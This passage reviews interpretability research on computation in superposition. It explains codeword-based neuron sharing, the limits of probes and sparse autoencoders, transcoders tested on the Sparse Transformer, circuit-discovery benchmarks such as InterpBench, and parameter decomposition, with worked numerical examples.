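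In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) changed the loss to the fourth power of the error. Under this loss, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 16 errors of 1/2. The difference is clear if the network shares its neurons evenly, so that the output for each active feature is 1/2 and the other 99 outputs are each wrong by about 0.05.

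| Solution | Total squared error | Total fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 functions perfect, 50 ignored | 50 | 50 |
| All 100 shared evenly | About 50 | About 6 |

The inputs had two active features on average, so the calculation for one active feature is only approximate here, but the results still fit it well. With squared error, the network learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean, which measures how unevenly the errors were spread, was 0.999 with squared error and 0.031 with the fourth power. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave similarly even errors, so the result isn't specific to an exponent of 4. The solution that computes half the functions and ignores the rest had a fourth-power loss about 28 times that of the network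 trained with the fourth power.

### How the trained network shares its neurons

For each feature, a few neurons have large positive input weights, around 0.34, and the rest have small negative ones, around −0.02. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the neurons with large weights the feature's codeword. Each codeword contains five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords. When a single positive input arrives, its codeword neurons activate and the ReLU sets the others to zero. The output weights then read out each feature from roughly the same neurons.

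To test whether the codeword identifies the feature, they moved the activations that one feature produced to the codeword neurons of another, for every pair of features with codewords of equal length. The second feature's output was always the largest, so the network identifies a feature by which neurons respond, not by their exact activations.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then replaced the trained weights with a simpler description. It uses one value for all weights inside codewords, one for all weights outside them, and one scale for the output matrix, which is otherwise calculated from the input weights. This gave a loss about 1.13 times that of the trained network. The description also requires a list of codewords, but many lists work. A designed code with five neurons per feature and small overlaps gave 1.12 times the trained loss, while a random code with no attempt to reduce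 overlaps gave 1.90 times. Keeping overlaps between codewords small thus matters more than which neurons each feature uses. The three values leave out some variation in the trained weights, which they can only partly explain.

Spreading the errors evenly across features increases the total error. When one feature is active, its output is about 0.81 times the correct value. If the 100 features' own readings add up to 81 and the outputs span at most 50 dimensions, the squares of all the readings must add up to at least 81²/50, or about 131. The total squared error is then at least 100 − 162 + 131 = 69, compared with 50 for the half-and-half solution. Most of this error comes from false readings on inactive features, which are typically about 0.08 when the active feature has a value of 1. The training loss includes these false readings, but the comparison of features' errors leaves them out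 because it covers only cases in which the feature itself is positive.

The network therefore computes all 100 functions only approximately. If one input is 1 and another is 0.1, the output for the weaker input should be about 0.08, which is no larger than the typical interference from the stronger one. This is still computation in superposition, because every function has a recognisable output and the functions share neurons. But the small values would be hard to use in a later layer.

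Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point to concurrent work by Gibson (2026) in which a network with one hidden layer also learned binary codes. The network's task was to report which inputs were active, regardless of their size. This yes-or-no output is closer to the constructions of Hänni and colleagues and easier to clean up with a threshold.

### From one layer to several

These trained networks have one hidden layer and no attention, so they show that training can produce computation in superposition within a single step, but not that a transformer can run a multi-step algorithm this way. In the main experiment, each input and output also has its own dimension, so only the neurons have to be shared.

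Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested a variant closer to a compressed transformer, which had 50 neurons and also stored the 100 features in 50 dimensions. The errors were spread less evenly than before, with a ratio of 0.20 instead of 0.03, but this was still far below the 0.999 of the half-and-half solution. In a network ten times as large, with 1,000 features, 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, the ratio was 0.06. For these variants, they checked only how evenly the errors were spread, not whether the networks used codewords.

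Language models also differ in their loss, which is next-token cross-entropy with no separate target for each intermediate result. Whether this loss favours many approximate features or fewer exact ones depends on how later layers use them.

Stacking copies of the trained layer would not be enough, because a ReLU should leave a positive number unchanged, but each copy would reduce it to 0.81 of its value. After five layers, only about 0.35 of the original value would remain. A later layer could scale the values back up, but it would scale up the interference too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether superposition would still arise in deeper networks, and whether training would produce anything like the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues.

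## What interpretability methods recover

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could identify codewords in their trained layer because they had chosen its inputs and outputs. For most trained transformers, researchers have to infer the features from the activations, the weights, or what happens when they change something. Every method for this makes an assumption about what a feature is, and the best way to check it is to try the method on a network whose features or circuits are already known.

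### Linear probes

A linear probe can only test for a variable that the researcher has chosen in advance. A high score shows that the variable is linearly decodable, but does not identify the direction in which the network stores it.

Suppose the residual stream stores two features with the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). To read x₁ without interference, a probe must be orthogonal to w₂, and to read x₂ without interference, it must be orthogonal to w₁. The two error-free probes are therefore p₁ = (1, −0.75) and p₂ = (0, 1.25). Their cosine similarity is −0.6, while that of the features is +0.6, so a table of dot products between probes can look very different from the features' overlap matrix.

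Changing the stream along a probe direction can also have side effects. In this example, p₁ equals 1.56w₁ − 0.94w₂, so adding p₁ to the stream raises x₁ by 1.56 and lowers x₂ by 0.94.

### Probes and SAEs in a maze solver

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because earlier work had struggled to change a maze solver's behaviour using directions from probes. Their mazes are grids of up to 7 × 7 cells with only one route between any two cells. The prompt lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, with a semicolon after each, and then gives a start and a target. The model must write out the path.

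Two six-layer transformers with 512-dimensional residual streams solve mazes but encode position differently. One adds a learned vector for each position in the prompt to the stream, and it solved 96.6% of mazes. The other uses rotary embeddings, which bring position into the attention scores instead, and it solved 94.3%. In both models, first-layer heads copy the two cells of a connection to the semicolon after it, so each semicolon can hold one connection.

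The researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream after the first layer. Replacing the stream with the SAEs' reconstruction did not change the models' behaviour. They then looked for latents, or dictionary entries, that showed whether a maze contained a given connection.

In the rotary model, one latent was enough for each connection. The model with learned positions used two, one specific to the connection and one active for all connections. Spies and colleagues suspect that this model does not fully separate position from maze structure, so its code for a connection combines the two. This could explain why probes had failed, since moving the residual stream along a single probe direction would also change the shared latent.

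To test whether the models use these latents, the team switched them on or off at the semicolons and checked whether the path changed to fit the altered maze. Adding a connection worked more often than removing one, but the two changes differ in size. Adding a connection sets its latent to a high value at every semicolon, while removing one changes little except at the semicolon where the latent was active.

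In the model with learned positions, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases and removing one never did. The failed removals are weak evidence about the latents, because the prompts in that test contained more connections than the model had seen in training, and it could not solve those mazes anyway. Surprisingly, the model could sometimes use an extra connection added through the SAE even when writing the same connection into the prompt would have made it fail.

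These experiments are good evidence that the models use the latents. They are not evidence of superposition, because a 7 × 7 grid has only 84 possible connections, and a 512-dimensional stream can give each its own dimension.

### Accurate reconstructions of the wrong features

An SAE needs no list of variables, but it relies on the assumption that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions. Cui and colleagues concluded that an SAE generally cannot recover the true features unless they are extremely sparse. In their analysis, an ideal SAE learns the right directions but computes feature activations with a ReLU, so features that are active together interfere. The table shows their two examples.

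| Directions | True values | Stored vector | Values the SAE reads | Reconstructed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature alone, two opposed | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | (0.5, 0.2) |
| Three at 120 degrees | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | (0.17, 0.30) | 0.3, 0, 0 | (0, 0.30) |

In the first row, the opposed features partly cancel. Two of the three values are wrong by 0.8, yet the reconstruction is perfect. SAE training minimises reconstruction error, so the loss doesn't show the mistake. In the second row, the squared reconstruction error is 0.03, while the squared errors in the features add up to 0.5.

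The SAE's error is partly due to information missing from the vector. Values of 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same vector as values of 0.2 and 0, so no method could distinguish the two pairs from this vector alone.

The analysis also leaves out the activation penalty that many SAEs use. Reconstruction alone may not identify the features. In a plane, four latents pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes reconstruct every vector exactly, however the axes are rotated. This seems to contradict the claim by Cui and colleagues that the best solution is unique when features are extremely sparse, at least for four features stored as two opposed pairs. An activation penalty favours the true directions, because a lone feature of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1 when the axes align with them and 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 when the axes are rotated by 45 degrees.

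The L1 penalty in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can favor merging variables that are always active together, such as the token and the position in an algorithm. If "this token is x" and "this is position 2" have perpendicular directions of length 1, two separate latents have activations that sum to 2, while a single latent for the combination has an activation of only 1.41. With four letters and five positions, an SAE with enough latents could lower its loss by learning 20 combinations instead of nine separate values. Each latent would be easy to interpret, but it would represent a token-position pair rather than one of the program's variables.

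Cui and colleagues tested their theory on 200 artificial features stored in 20 dimensions. As the features became sparser, each latent responded to fewer of them. They also proposed giving more weight in the loss to dimensions that seem to represent fewer features. In the language model Pythia-160M, latents trained this way scored an average of 3.8 percentage points higher on how easily another language model could describe them. A higher score does not show that the latents match the model's own features.

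### Transcoders and the Sparse Transformer

A transcoder also has a large dictionary with few active entries, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. Each latent reads from one direction and writes to another, so a transcoder describes what a layer computes as well as what the residual stream contains. It assumes that the layer's computation on each token can be split into a few of these read-write steps.

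In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model in which they could compare transcoders and SAEs against known directions. The model has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and they trained it on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. The layer's output is therefore a sum of up to eight known vectors, which is the form an SAE assumes. Many of the 8,192 vectors must overlap because they share only 256 dimensions.

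Treating the neurons as the true features is a choice, so the team tested whether people could understand them. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from an ordinary transformer with the same language-modelling loss.

Korznikov and colleagues compared a transcoder with an SAE on the middle layer, giving both the correct number of latents (8,192) and the correct number active at once (eight). The transcoder's error, relative to the size of the output, was 0.010, and the SAE's was 0.038. For every neuron, they also found the learned writing direction closest to its true output vector. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

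The transcoder's cosine similarity of 0.709 is still far from exact recovery, since it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. For comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.24.

The transcoder also did better when the team changed the number of active latents or the rule for choosing them. The table gives averages over three training runs.

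| Setting | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder similarity | SAE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 active latents | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| 4 active latents | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| 16 active latents | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| 8 on average, chosen across a batch | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Dictionaries nested inside one another | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

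The result is surprising because the SAE has the easier task. It receives the vector it has to reconstruct, while the transcoder has to predict its target from the layer's input. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can reach a low error using directions that are geometrically convenient but that the computation doesn't use. A transcoder has to reproduce the layer's response to many inputs, which rules out more of these directions.

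The transcoder's advantage may come from having almost the same structure as this MLP layer. The variations in the table only partly address this, because all of them still read linearly, select a few latents and write linearly. The advantage may be smaller in other networks. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders with SAEs in six settings in an image generator and found transcoders comparable or modestly better at equal sparsity. It compared reconstruction because the image generator's true features are unknown.

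Korznikov and colleagues then compressed the same layer into an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons. When an original neuron was active, about 20 of the new neurons accounted for 80% of the activity. Conversely, about 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of each new neuron's activity. The new neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of those original neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairings.

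Original neurons that were often active together tended to share new neurons. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the first concerns shared neurons and the second concerns directions in the stream.

The Sparse Transformer is a good test of methods for MLP layers, but the comparison covers only one layer of one small model. Many of the model's neurons respond to surface patterns or simple story events, such as a character learning a lesson. Its attention layers have no known units, so researchers cannot yet use it to test whether a method correctly tracks an intermediate result from one step of an algorithm to the next.

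### Ablation and circuit discovery

Ablation tests whether a component matters by replacing its output and measuring the effect on the answer. The result depends on the replacement. Suppose a head always writes 5, which carries no information about the input, and a later layer needs that constant to calculate the answer. Setting the head's output to zero changes the answer, but replacing it with its average, which is also 5, does not.

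A component can also seem unimportant because other components can perform the same function. For one prompt in the Sparse Transformer, the correct next word was "mirror". Keeping only three neurons preserved 96% of the full model's probability for that word, but removing only those three still left 91%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways.

Removing one direction also damages any features that overlap with it. If performance then drops on several tasks, researchers without a list of features cannot tell whether the direction itself plays a role in all of them or whether the drop comes from damage to overlapping features.

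Circuit-discovery methods automate these tests to search for a small set of heads, MLP layers and connections that can perform a task. The circuit they find can show which layers exchange results, but not which directions represent those results.

Compiled transformers have known circuits, but some tests on them are too easy. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes an SAE-based method that scored perfectly on four compiled programs, including `frac_prevs`, reversal and sorting. An attention component counted as part of the true circuit if it wrote anything significant to the residual stream, so the method only had to separate working components from idle ones.

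### InterpBench

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *INTERPBENCH* that compiled transformers are too unlike trained ones to be a fair test of interpretability methods. Compiled transformers have mostly zero weights and activations, have no features in superposition, and use only a small part of their activations. Compressing the residual stream, as Lindner and colleagues did, does not solve this, because components that consist entirely of zeros stay that way.

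Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to follow the compiled circuits. They gave each model up to four heads per layer, so that some heads could have no role. The training method replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another, then checks whether the answer changes as it would in the program.

The program `frac_prevs` computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". At the second letter, it gives 1/2 for "x, a" and 1 for "x, x". MLP 1 marks each "x", so replacing its output on "x, a" with its output on "x, x" changes the program's answer from 1/2 to 1. The training loss penalises the new transformer if the same swap gives a different answer.

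This was not enough in an earlier version of the method, because spare components could also learn to affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which applies if the answer changes from 1/2 when they swap the output of a head that has no role in the circuit. They trained their 16 main models until these tests and the matching swaps succeeded every time on held-out data.

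The resulting weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinary trained transformer. The team also measured accuracy after removing the components that a circuit-discovery method had rejected. The new models' accuracy followed that of ordinary models more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did.

Replacing components outside the circuit with their average output did not change the answers, but setting them to zero sometimes did. One explanation is that the training penalty allows such a component to contribute a constant, like the head that always writes 5. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that many researchers consider setting outputs to zero unreliable.

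The team compared five circuit-discovery methods by how well they ranked true connections above false ones.

| Method | How it judges a connection or component | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removes connections and measures the effect | Best or joint best overall |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates the effect from gradients at several points | No significant difference from ACDC |
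| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections to switch off | Significantly worse than ACDC, close to the integrated-gradient method |
| Subnetwork probing on components | Learns which components to switch off | Clearly worse than ACDC |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates the effect from a single gradient | Poor |

An earlier comparison found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. On InterpBench, a randomly chosen ACDC result beats a randomly chosen one from subnetwork probing on components about 74% of the time. The InterpBench models had very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them to perfect scores. This may have put some of the gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, so the ranking may partly reflect how the team made the models.

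The InterpBench models are not known to contain superposition. Gupta and colleagues say that each model performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition, and they did not test SAEs for similar reasons. They also matched whole heads and MLP layers to the program, so the feature directions are unknown. A method can therefore score well by finding the right circuit without revealing how the residual stream stores the results.

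### Parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues introduced parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They write a network's weights as a sum of components and look for the set that gives the shortest description of the network's behaviour on each input. The components should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for each input.

In the toy model with five features in two dimensions, the 2 × 5 matrix W has one column for each feature direction, so W is the sum of five matrices, each containing one column and zeros elsewhere. If only feature 3 is active, removing the other four matrices changes nothing because they multiply zero. One can also split W into its two rows, but then the network generally needs both parts whenever any feature is active.

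If each feature is active 5% of the time, an input needs an average of 0.25 of the column components or about 0.45 of the row components. The method therefore favours columns, which match the features. If all five features are always active, the network needs five column components or two row components, so the method favours rows instead. Like an SAE, the method relies on sparsity to identify separate features.

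Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper and easier to tune. Their components each consist of one direction for reading and one for writing within a single weight matrix. For each input, small auxiliary networks predict how important each component is, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the component by

g + (1 − g)r,

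where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 stays unchanged, while one with g = 0 keeps only a random fraction of its strength. The network must still give its original answer, and the components must add up to the original weights. A penalty pushes g as low as possible, so it should stay high only for components that the network needs on that input.

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 20 components on the toy model. Five matched the columns of W, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths averaging 0.993 times the true lengths. The rest were negligible. The original method had made the components about 10% too short. The new method also recovered all the directions in a network with 40 features in ten dimensions.

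They then inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, in the middle of the toy model. The method found two components, the fewest that can add up to this matrix. As its dictionary grows, an SAE or transcoder may split such a linear step into ever finer latents. Parameter decomposition discourages this by requiring the components to add up to the original weights.

The correct mechanisms are harder to specify for a network that computes. For the 50-neuron network that approximates 100 functions, the new method divided the input weights into 100 components but treated the output weights as a single 50-dimensional block. The original method had divided the output weights into 100 components too. Bushnaq and colleagues think the new result is more accurate and attribute the earlier one to a poorly chosen setting, but they had not known beforehand which result to expect.

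An algorithm with two copying steps is a closer test of multi-step computation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a two-layer transformer that has to move information from a marker to the next token, then from that token to a later copy of the marker. The task forces the network to form an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what followed it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that parameter decomposition has identified induction heads in a small transformer of this kind.

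*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* warns that components the original network does not need can learn new computations when the decomposition covers only a small part of the model. The result may be a smaller circuit that gives the same answers but does not show how the original network computes them.

Random removal can miss another kind of error. Suppose two components judged unneeded push the answer by +1 and −1. Their effects cancel when both are present, and removing both also leaves the answer unchanged. Keeping a random fraction of each gives an average squared error of only 1/6, but removing just one gives a squared error of 1. The 2026 method searches for such harmful combinations during training, so components have to be safe to remove in any combination.

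Bushnaq and colleagues used this method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that it balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders did, and that it found attention components that span several heads. They also edited some weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) extends parameter decomposition to Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b, using 36,864 components, of which about 32 are in use at a time.

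These models are far larger than the toy networks, but there is no known list of their mechanisms to check results against. Bushnaq and colleagues note that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. A successful edit shows that a component has a predictable effect, though other decompositions might allow the same edit.

### Whether the algorithm uses a direction

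Activations alone cannot show whether the algorithm uses a direction that a method has recovered. For example, a compiled program that computes the running fraction of "x" and one that computes the running fraction of "a" start with identical activations if they share a vocabulary and layout. A probe or an SAE trained on those activations would recover `tokens:a` equally well for both programs, although only the second program uses it. The programs differ in the weights of the next layer.

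Changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes is a stronger test, but it can also mislead. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, u and v. On ordinary inputs, u is 1 or −1 and v is always 0. Later layers ignore u and output v as the answer. The diagonal direction (1, 1) appears to carry information, since the stream's position along it varies with u. If an input with u = 1 is given the diagonal position of an input with u = −1, the vector changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1) and the answer from 0 to −1.

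The network never uses this variable, even though the diagonal passes both tests: it predicts the variable, and changing the value along the diagonal alters the answer. The swap changed the answer only because it gave v a value that no ordinary input produces. This is easy to see with two coordinates and known weights, but in a trained transformer, researchers would have to check whether the altered vector resembles ordinary activations and trace which later weights respond to it.
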